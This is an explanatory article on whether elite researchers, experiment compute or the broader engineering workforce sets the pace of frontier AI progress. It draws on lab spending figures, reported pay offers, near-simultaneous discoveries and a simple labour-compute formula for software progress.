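# What sets the pace of AI progress: top researchers, compute or the wider workforce

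## How people and chips produce AI progress

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab improves its models using two main inputs, the work of its technical staff and the calculations its chips carry out, known as compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

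AI systems now do part of the staff's work, while people do the rest. Forecasters disagree about how much this partial automation speeds up progress, and much of their disagreement is about what labs are short of. If a lab has spare chips but too few people to use them, AI that writes code should help a great deal. If experiments are already ready to run but waiting for chips, faster coding mostly makes the queue longer. If the lab runs plenty of experiments but picks the wrong ones, extra code and extra chips both help less than they could.

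### One idea on its way to a model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Most ideas need several rounds of both. An example would be a new filter that drops low-quality web pages from a model's training text.

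Proposing the filter takes a researcher thought and conversation but almost no compute. Someone also has to decide to pursue this idea ahead of others, since each test will use a week of someone's time and a share of the chips.

An engineer then writes the filter, runs it over the text collection and sets up a fair comparison. The chips still do little. The human work goes well beyond typing: *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) counts under engineering the choice of what to build, the structure of the code and the meetings with other engineers. Keeping the machinery alive belongs here too. At Anthropic a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and the company puts the diagnosis at two to three days of normal work. (Claude, Anthropic's own model, did it in about two hours.)

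The lab then uses its chips to train two small models with the same amount of compute, one on the filtered text and one on the old text, and compares them. Experiment compute is the compute a lab uses to test research ideas. Some writers call it "R&D compute", but others use that term for all the compute used in development, including training the finished model.

Someone then has to interpret the result. Suppose the filtered text gives a slightly better model. The difference may be noise, or it may show up on one test but not the next. The filter may have helped only because it happened to keep more computer code. Working out which of these is true takes almost no compute, but a mistake can lead researchers to use a lot of it on a dead end. Research taste means skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them.

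If the result looks real, the lab repeats the test with larger models, because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites a comparison of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. A lab that had tested only at the smaller size would have badly underestimated it. Other ideas presumably help less at larger scales, and the only sure way to find out is to do the larger run. According to Epoch AI, most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments because labs need to check whether ideas scale.

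The filter finally goes into the recipe for the next model, along with the other changes that survived. After a few last trial runs, which Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", engineers start and monitor the run that produces the model. The compute used in this run is called training compute.

Anthropic describes most AI progress as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart.

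The final training run also accounts for a small part of compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for developing models in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released, so experiments alone account for somewhat less than the remainder. The figures also measure spending rather than how much the chips were used. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail, people debug, and there are gaps between runs. Some of that idle time presumably occurs because the next step depends on a person.

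The split between the two kinds of compute can change from one model to the next. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it overall, because the company's development spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. That sum also covers serving customers.

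### Software progress and effective compute

Suppose a model trained on the filtered text reaches a given level of ability with half the training compute. That saving is software progress, which means an improvement in algorithms, data or methods that gives more capability from the same training compute. If the lab also doubles its training compute, the old methods would need four times the original compute to match the new model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from software.

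The older term "algorithmic progress" suggests clever mathematics, but better data may account for most of the gains. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute that had gone into training BERT. (Somebody had to train BERT first, of course.)

Nobody knows precisely how fast AI software is progressing. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Labs seldom publish how much compute they used, and capability tests stop being useful within a few years, once models get nearly everything right. Researchers debating what sets the pace are therefore trying to explain a rate they can measure only to within an order of magnitude or so.

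### Number, speed and quality

Research labour is all the work, by people or AI, of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading results. It includes many kinds of task. To measure how much of its development work Claude does, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, 378 of them at the finest, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Research labour by AI also requires compute, since AI agents run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues keep the chips that run AI researchers separate from experiment compute, and it is easiest to think of these chips as a source of labour.

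"More labour" can mean more people, faster people or better people, and these have different effects.

Adding people brings diminishing returns even when the newcomers are as good as the people already there, because they duplicate each other's experiments and have to keep each other informed. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this the "stepping on toes" effect, a term from economics.

Making researchers faster is worth more than adding researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, imagines each researcher in a "time warp bubble", living through ten days for every day outside. Such a researcher has no extra colleagues to brief, and can finish one experiment and use what it taught them in the next while an ordinary researcher is still writing the first. The chips are outside the bubble, though, and run no faster. Labour uplift measures this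 kind of speed. It is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI has sped up research at one lab.

The post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives readers a way to test their views on how much the number and speed of researchers matter. It describes a hypothetical lab with the same total compute as a real one, but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this lab to achieve far less should also expect a large, fast workforce of AI researchers to achieve far more. To expect it to do about as well, one must believe that progress depends almost entirely on compute.

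The quality of researchers matters separately from their number and speed. A researcher with better judgment about which experiments to run gets more out of the same hours and chips, because fewer of the experiments turn out to be pointless. Ten average researchers may not be able to replace that person. One average researcher working ten times as fast may not be able to either, because they would use up the chips' time on average experiments sooner.

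### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

When people argue about the bottleneck in AI research, they sometimes mean the input, such as staff or chips, that would speed a lab up most if it had one per cent more of it now. At other times they mean an input whose shortage limits the lab's progress however much it has of the others.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, works through a similar cap within labour itself. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and research needs the two in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes. Even if coding took no time, output could at most double, because the other work would fill the whole week. Economists call inputs like these complements. There would be no such cap if the two kinds of work were substitutes, like butter and margarine, where more of one makes up for a lack of the other.

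A "bottleneck" can mean the input that would raise output most if a little more were added now, or the input that eventually caps output, and these can be different inputs. A lab with many chips and few engineers gains most from hiring. If it keeps hiring without buying more chips, each new engineer may help less than the last until compute caps its output. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* plots a curve in which output rises with added labour and flattens towards a ceiling. Two people can therefore agree that adding labour helps more than adding chips today but disagree about what a million AI researchers would achieve with today's chips. A forecast for next year depends mainly on the value of a little more labour, while a forecast for full automation depends on whether there is a cap and how high it is.

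### The simplest formula

Researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it in setting out the usual model. Its best-known version comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model):

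rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

"Labour" here means speed, in the time-warp sense, and replacing it with headcount would overstate the gain from hiring. The exponents measure how strongly the rate of progress responds to each input. A 1% increase in labour raises it by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in experiment compute raises it by about 0.45%. The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that a lab whose staff and experiment compute both became X times faster would make progress X times as fast.

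Doubling labour while experiment compute stays the same multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Quadrupling labour multiplies it by 4^0.55, or about 2.14. To double the rate through labour alone, people would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. Doubling experiment compute alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.45, or about 1.37.

Overall AI progress responds less to labour than software progress does, because part of it comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers do not make those runs larger. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to software and one third to training compute. On that split, quadrupling labour makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times.

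All these results describe the pace at one moment. Cotra points out that easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so labour would have to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace.

The exponents are judgement calls. Greenblatt finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and 0.3 and 0.7 too, and trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The choice matters a good deal:

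| Exponents (labour / experiment compute) | Rate if labour doubles | Rate if labour quadruples | Labour speed-up needed to double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 1.62× | 2.64× | 2.7× |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 1.46× | 2.14× | 3.5× |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 1.23× | 1.52× | 10× |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties algorithmic progress to compute investment, which in effect gives labour an exponent of zero.

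The formula leaves out two things that matter for the rest of the debate. The first is a cap on how far labour can replace chips. In the formula, enough extra labour always makes up for scarce chips. More general formulas let the ease of substitution vary, so they allow a cap, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two of them to data from four labs and got diverging results. The second is a separate term for quality. If a lab's researchers chose experiments so well that twice as many led to an equally useful improvement, software progress would double with no more hours or chips. Making everyone work twice as fast would multiply it by only 1.46.

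Forecasters who think a few top researchers set the pace argue that the choice of experiments determines how much a lab learns from its chips, and that very few people choose well. Those who emphasize compute argue that good ideas are plentiful, but that each has to wait for enough chips to test whether it works at scale. Those who emphasize the whole engineering workforce argue that most of the time between an idea and a finished model is spent building, running and repairing things, so progress depends on how much of this work gets done.

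## The view that a few top researchers set the pace

On this view, a frontier lab's speed depends mostly on a few dozen people who decide what it tries. Many other people, and increasingly AI, can carry out the plan, but doing so faster helps little if the plan is wrong. If this view is right, AI that mainly writes code should speed up progress much less than the amount of code it writes suggests.

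### Small teams and large advances

In July 2025, a month after setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that frontier research needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head", as The Stack reported. That September he put the number at 50 to 100 people, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'*. By June 2026 he thought a dozen or a couple of dozen would be enough, as Çıtak (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*.

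Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that his statement "talent density beats talent mass" was becoming "more true every month" (*dario-talent* reproduces the exchange). In the same interview, he said he would prefer a company of 100 excellent, committed people to a company of 1,000 with 200 such people and 800 ordinary big-tech employees, because people who trust each other's ability and motives need fewer rules and less process. This argument is about how hard it is to coordinate people, and someone could accept it while thinking that excellent researchers are fairly common.

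A lab short of compute for experiments would also choose a small team, because each extra researcher would mostly take chips from the others. Zuckerberg promised his recruits "unparalleled compute", and SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says he thought Meta fell short in both talent and compute. His small group is also part of a much larger organization. Fortune (2025) described Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, as overseeing thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers.

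The field's history supports this view better than the slogans do. Eight people at Google wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, and trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips. Ten people, nearly all at OpenAI, wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as its size, data and compute grow. That result gave labs a reason to spend far more on training.

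A correction to the scaling laws shows how much one piece of judgement can matter. The 2020 paper advised labs with ten times the compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger but use only about 1.8 times as much training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on almost every test. The team traced part of the earlier mistake to a detail of experimental design, the schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step). The mistake had led labs to use training compute inefficiently for two years. But the team trained over 400 models to make the correction, so it took compute as well as judgement.

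The credits for these advances also include other kinds of work. A footnote in the Transformer paper lists who did what. One author proposed replacing the older design with attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each word to the others, and another proposed several of the key mathematical components. Two more spent long days on a new codebase that, according to the footnote, greatly improved the results and sped up the research. OpenAI named about twenty "foundational contributors" among the well over a hundred people it listed for o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). One of these foundational contributors, Noam Brown, told Reuters that he had picked OpenAI because it would commit both people and compute to the work he cared about, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Google and xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling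 out millions*.

Short author lists are weak evidence that a few people set the pace, because most machine-learning papers have them, including those that led to no further progress. To show this, we would need to know that others given the same chips would have done much worse. Many people think top researchers' pay settles that question.

### What the pay offers prove

Companies that see each other's work up close have offered a few researchers enormous sums. In May 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions* reported that Google DeepMind had offered top researchers $20 million a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described later offers from Meta of more than $100 million for the first year, and cited WIRED for packages of up to $300 million over four years. The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up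 Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal valued it at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025).

Reports of these offers conflict. Most of the money was stock, and the $1.5 billion figure assumed top bonuses and a strong share price. Tulloch turned that offer down, joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, and left in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called reports of the $300 million packages false and said that people had "misrepresented" the company's pay "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. SemiAnalysis puts the typical offer to people Meta was poaching for the new team at $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what their peers got. But according to Axios, the New York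 Times found that offers to elite researchers were more typically in the tens of millions.

Even the lower figures are extraordinary, but someone can be paid a hundred times as much as a colleague without being vastly better at the job. *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, explains why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. One reason is that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, so several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. The other is that technology lets one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. A slightly better singer can then win most of the market and earn far more than the rest.

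A researcher's skill is worth more to a lab when they direct more compute. Suppose someone directs $1 billion of experiment compute a year and chooses experiments 5% better than the next-best candidate, so that the lab learns as much as it would from $1.05 billion directed by the other person. The better researcher is then worth about $50 million a year more to the lab. If they directed only $10 million of compute a year, the same skill would be worth $500,000.

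The same arithmetic can run backwards, from the reported pay to the edge in judgement that would justify it:

| Reported offer | Pay per year | Edge needed when directing $1 billion a year | Edge needed when directing $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, top researchers (Reuters) | $20 million | 2% | 0.4% |
| Meta, $200 million over four years (SemiAnalysis) | $50 million | 5% | 1% |
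| Meta, $300 million over four years (Axios) | $75 million | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Meta to Tulloch, up to $1.5 billion over six years (Axios) | $250 million | 25% | 5% |

The calculations count the whole salary as a premium over the next-best candidate, which slightly overstates the edge. They also assume that one person directs that much compute. Few people probably have sole control of $5 billion in chips, though a research leader may influence how a lab uses more than that.

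A lab could rationally pay such a person an enormous salary even if their departure would slow progress only slightly. Suppose the $1 billion is the lab's entire experiment budget. If "5% better" means the person is worth 5% more experiment compute, the lab could pay them $50 million a year. In Greenblatt's formula, that much extra compute speeds up software progress by only about 2.2% (1.05^0.45 ≈ 1.022), so replacing them with the runner-up would slow it by about 2%. If "5% better" means instead that software progress runs 5% faster, the lab would need about 11% more compute to match it, and the person is worth roughly $115 million.

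Economists have found this pattern elsewhere. Scheuer and Werning (2015) note that pay differences among top earners "eclipse any apparent differences in skill". Frank, an economist who writes about winner-take-all markets, gives the example of a company earning $10 billion a year, where a chief executive who raises earnings by 3% is worth an extra $300 million. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th-best American chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, although the best earns several times as much.

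Rosen's account also fits the timing. Researchers presumably didn't become far more unequal in skill between 2023 and 2025, but the budgets they could direct grew enormously. Meta alone spent $72 billion on capital investment in 2025 and forecast up to $135 billion for 2026 (Fortune, 2026), though much of that serves its other products. Pay is lower in China, where most labs have far less compute. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite packages at up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports pay of over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for a handful of people at each company, still well below Meta's reported offers. Salaries in general are also lower in China, so this comparison is only suggestive.

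None of this shows that the skill gap *is* small. A researcher who doubled what a lab learned from $1 billion of compute would be worth about $1 billion a year, but the lab might not have to pay nearly that much. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called $100 million packages "pretty cheap" next to the value such people create, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026). *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2018), a lecture in MIT's labour economics course, covers models in which earnings can be far more unequal than ability and "never the reverse". The spread in pay would then be an upper limit on the spread in skill, but only if pay tracks value as closely as those models assume. Settling the size of the gap requires measuring research taste directly.

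### What else a salary buys

A lab may want a researcher for reasons that have little to do with the researcher's future judgement, and some of those reasons could explain much of what it pays.

A company that hires a rival's researcher may be after knowledge of the rival's methods. Chinese researchers speak of a model's "recipe", meaning its size, data mix, training approach and the tricks that make it work. Competitors can't find most of this in papers, and working it out by trial and error can cost tens of millions of yuan per full experiment. 华尔街见闻 describes candidates giving away their teams' methods as early as the job interview, and quotes a recruiter who thinks only about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training effort. Some of those people may have outstanding taste, but others may only have been present when a company with enough chips worked out what to do. The knowledge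 of this second group would give the company that hired them a large one-time speedup and do much less for the field as a whole.

A well-known hire can also bring others along. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Within days Bloomberg reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two key researchers on Google's Gemini models who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, were also moving to Anthropic. 凤凰网's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), retelling a Business Insider article, offers the simpler explanation that shares in a company about to go public may rise much more than Google's, though both explanations could be true.

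Labs also pay to keep people away from competitors. The clearest evidence is that Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses under which some departing researchers draw their normal salary for six to twelve months while doing no work (Fortune, 2025). 宁 argues that buyers generally bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the person, and that the premium goes to whichever step is currently scarcest. If the scarcest step changes, bids for the same person can fall even though their ability hasn't changed. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* explains that part of Meta's offers only replaced shares that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers.

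Investors also seem to think star researchers matter. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight people who wrote the Transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI in the same week that Jumper announced his move. Google had brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 5.08% on the next trading day, cutting its value by about $225 billion (Kim, 2026, *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*). The loss of the two researchers may not explain the whole fall, because SpaceX, in which Alphabet owns a stake, also fell sharply that day, and investors may have taken the departures as a sign of wider trouble at Google. Morningstar's *Alphabet* left its estimate of the company's value unchanged, citing the chips, data centres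 and products it still had.

### How soon someone else would have got there

A researcher who makes a great discovery may not change the pace much if another group was about to make it. Separate groups have made several of the same AI advances at nearly the same time, which suggests that if one group hadn't made them, another soon would have.

The clearest case of two labs independently developing essentially the same method is from early 2021. On 5 January OpenAI presented CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs collected online. On 11 February Google researchers posted a paper on ALIGN, which used essentially the same method on 1.8 billion pairs. Five weeks is almost certainly too little time to collect that much data, train the model and write the paper, so Google's team must have been well under way before it heard of CLIP.

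Reasoning models followed each other quickly too. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, and Google released one on 19 December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 with an account of its method, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published Kimi k1.5 on the same day. Both companies had found that a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers, worked without the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had expected to need.

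Defenders of this view reply that followers move fast only once someone has shown that an approach works. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and kept its training method secret, but it did announce that the model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. A competitor that knows an approach can work will keep going after failed experiments that might otherwise have made it give up. If so, the group that first made the approach work is partly responsible for how fast other labs follow.

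The reply has some force for reasoning models and very little for CLIP. But DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, and applied it to mathematics, in February 2024, seven months before o1. So it would probably have reached something like R1 without OpenAI's example, though perhaps much later.

Scaling laws are harder for either side to claim as evidence. In December 2017, two years before OpenAI's better-known paper, researchers at Baidu reported that errors fall predictably with more data in translation, speech, images and language modelling. So the observation didn't depend on OpenAI's researchers. But OpenAI acted on it by training GPT-3 at a scale few others were attempting. It's plausible that a few people there made that bet earlier than anyone else would have, though they also had the money to make it.

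A lead of a few months can matter a great deal to one company. At Epoch AI's tenfold-a-year estimate of software progress, a lab four months ahead across all its methods needs less than half its rival's training compute to build an equally good model. If being first also brings most of the customers, that alone could justify very high pay. Losing the leading group would delay the whole field only until the next group arrived, which looks like weeks for CLIP and perhaps months for reasoning models. The Transformer is harder to judge. A month before Google's paper, researchers at Facebook had published a translation model that also dropped the older step-by-step design, but they built it on convolutions, a technique from image recognition. Somebody might have tried attention alone within the year, or the field might have spent several years improving convolutions first.

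## The view that compute sets the pace

People who think compute sets the pace explain much of the field's history by when labs got enough chips to try their ideas. For example, OpenAI and Google may have built nearly the same image model within five weeks of each other because both had recently acquired enough chips to try it. On this view, good researchers still help by picking better ideas to test, but the supply of chips determines how fast ideas can be tested.

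### Thirty copies of every colleague

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a thought experiment with five researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. In the thought experiment, 30 AI copies replace each person at a company. Each copy has that person's skills and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the chips that run the copies are extra. This last assumption is generous, because a real lab might take those chips from experiments.

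The interviews took place in March 2024. Each researcher chose a past project of their own that had lasted at least a month, and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then did the same for AI progress as a whole. Converted into speed-ups, their answers were:

| Researcher | Own past project | Next 3 to 5 years' worth of AI progress | Next 10 years' worth or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2× to 3× |
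| 2 | 2× to 10× | 3.3× | no estimate |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly far more | no estimate | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× | 2.5× to 3.3× |
| 5 | no estimate | 3× | 5× to 10× |

Even a twentyfold speed-up is small for a 900-fold increase in labour. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, since the copies would wait as long as anyone else for the chips to finish.

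The estimates for single projects therefore imply different shares of time spent waiting for chips. If the copies do all the human work 30 times as fast and the experiments don't change, a project that originally spent about two thirds of its time waiting for chips goes 1.5 times as fast. For a project to go ten times as fast, it must have spent less than a tenth of its time waiting, or the copies must find a way to use less computing.

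Much of the disagreement was about that second possibility. Asked what would happen if experiments never had bugs, one researcher expected them to finish 5% faster and two expected them to finish two to five times as fast. (Some of the researchers counted it as a bug if they ran an experiment and then realised that it addressed the wrong question.) Estimates of the speedup from better-designed experiments ranged from 10% to fivefold, and estimates for running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher thought that competent people already choose experiments about as well as the noise in the data allows. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better choices could help enormously. These researchers could therefore agree that compute was the main constraint and still disagree about how much more people with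 good research taste could get out of it.

Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers working 30 times as fast would make software progress about 6.5 times as fast and overall progress about 4.7 times as fast. This calculation ignores the extra copies and uses the formula at the limit of where it applies. The result falls well inside the range the researchers gave, though their estimates were all guesses too.

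Five people is a very small sample, and Forethought found them through existing professional networks. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, which makes it more striking that they named compute. But most of them were predicting what would limit a lab with 900 times the labour. Only one is recorded as saying that compute was already the limit, because there was a backlog of experiments. Another said that fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further for some purpose) uses so little compute that talent limits it more than chips do.

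### Gains that grow with scale

A lab that is short of chips can run small experiments instead. The interviewees said that coding time usually limits these, so AI that codes quickly should let a lab run many more of them. But some techniques do little for small models. One researcher suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

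In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the gain from replacing older LSTMs with Transformers depends on scale. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error (a loss of 3.4 on their adjusted measure), and 29 times as much to reach a lower error of 2.5. At the amounts of compute in use in 2017, they estimated the gap at about 77 times.

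Most of the other changes they examined didn't behave like this. Replacing an older method of adjusting a model's weights with a newer one, Adam, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. So did the refinements that separate a modern Transformer from an early one. These results don't show that new ideas in general work only at scale, but the exception was one of the largest improvements in the field's history.

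A lab that adopted the Transformer would have seen its saving grow as it bought more chips, even if no one had a new idea, but stay the same if it bought none. Some of the past software progress that looks like the work of researchers therefore came from added hardware, and a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips might make slower software progress than the historical rate suggests.

The effect on the accounts can be large. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues calculated that the Transformer saved a factor of about seven, out of a total of about 20,000 from all algorithmic improvements in nine years. Since the savings multiply, they compared logarithms, and the Transformer came to about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of progress. With a factor of 77 the same sum gives 44%. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to the same work,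 so even this one paper's estimate depends on how one reads it.)

A lab doesn't necessarily have to run every experiment at full size. In the comparison that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer's advantage was already growing with scale in runs small enough for a single modern AI chip to finish in a few minutes. A lab that tested at several small sizes and fitted a trend to the results could have seen the gap widening long before it paid for a big run. Large experiments are unavoidable when the trend changes at larger sizes, or when a technique has no effect below some size. Nobody seems to have counted how often that happens, and the five interviewees disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones.

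### What labs spend, and what that reveals

Labs spend as if compute for research were valuable. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for customers, according to Epoch AI, which drew on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. (Microsoft paid separately for the OpenAI models in its own products.) In 2025 OpenAI's total cloud bill reached $16.3 billion, and the split between research and serving customers was roughly even. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on cloud compute at $6.8 billion in 2025, up from $2.5 billion the year before. More than half of the 2025 spending went to research and training, and the company's revenue that year was $4.5 billion.

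Denain and Wu compared three companies and found that each spent only a minority of its development budget on the final training runs of released models. They point out that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax, which spent the highest share on final runs, fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. If the expectation is right, knowing what works can replace a good deal of compute, at least for companies behind the frontier.

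Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers compute allocation and two other measures. Safety research took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, IT之家 reports. The company calls this figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability. Press accounts conflict over what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research, while IT之家 describes it as safety's share of AI-driven research. Neither outlet reports how compute was split between experiments, final training runs and customers, which would be the most useful figure here.

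Anthropic chose compute partly because outsiders can check it, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI progress by moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. The estimate presumably depends on how far AI labour could make up for the missing chips, so it doesn't show whether compute sets the pace.

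Comparing spending on compute and staff is harder, because labs pay researchers largely in shares. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion a year on development compute, about what OpenAI was on course to spend in 2025, and has 3,000 technical staff. If each costs $500,000 a year, the staff cost $1.5 billion and compute is 86% of the combined cost. If each costs $2 million, the staff cost $6 billion and compute is 60%.

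We could infer something about the value of a little more of each input from either split. A sensible lab moves money towards whichever input adds more progress per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. With staff at $6 billion, 1% more compute costs $90 million and 1% more staff costs $60 million. If the lab is content with that split, it must expect the extra compute to add about one and a half times as much progress as the extra staff. With staff at $1.5 billion, it must expect the extra compute to add six times as much.

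These ratios are consistent with the greater weight that Greenblatt's formula gives to labour, because the formula is about making people faster, while a lab's budget reflects the price of hiring more of them. The reasoning also assumes that the lab can buy as much of each input as it likes. If a lab can't get as many chips as it would buy at the current price, its budget understates what another chip is worth. The budget also understates the value of researchers whom the lab can't hire at any salary.

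We can infer almost nothing from spending shares about how much faster progress would be with a hundred times the labour. Consider two hypothetical labs that both split their budgets evenly between labour and compute, and gain equally from one more hire. The first follows a formula like Greenblatt's, with both exponents at 0.5, so a hundred times the labour makes its progress ten times as fast. In the second, people and chips replace each other less easily. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily they do so, is 1 in the first lab and, say, 0.5 in the second. A hundred times the labour then makes the second lab's progress 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labour could make it more than twice as fast. The two labs' accounts look identical today, and estimates of which lab is more realistic conflict.

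Tadepalli argues that if AI makes a lab's researchers faster, the lab also has a strong incentive to buy more chips, because each chip has more good uses. That makes it difficult to tell afterwards how much each input contributed. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli, who counts the extra chips separately, attributes less than half to it.

### Getting more chips

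A lab with money can't always get compute quickly. It needs chips, fast memory to supply them with data, and a building with enough electricity to run them.

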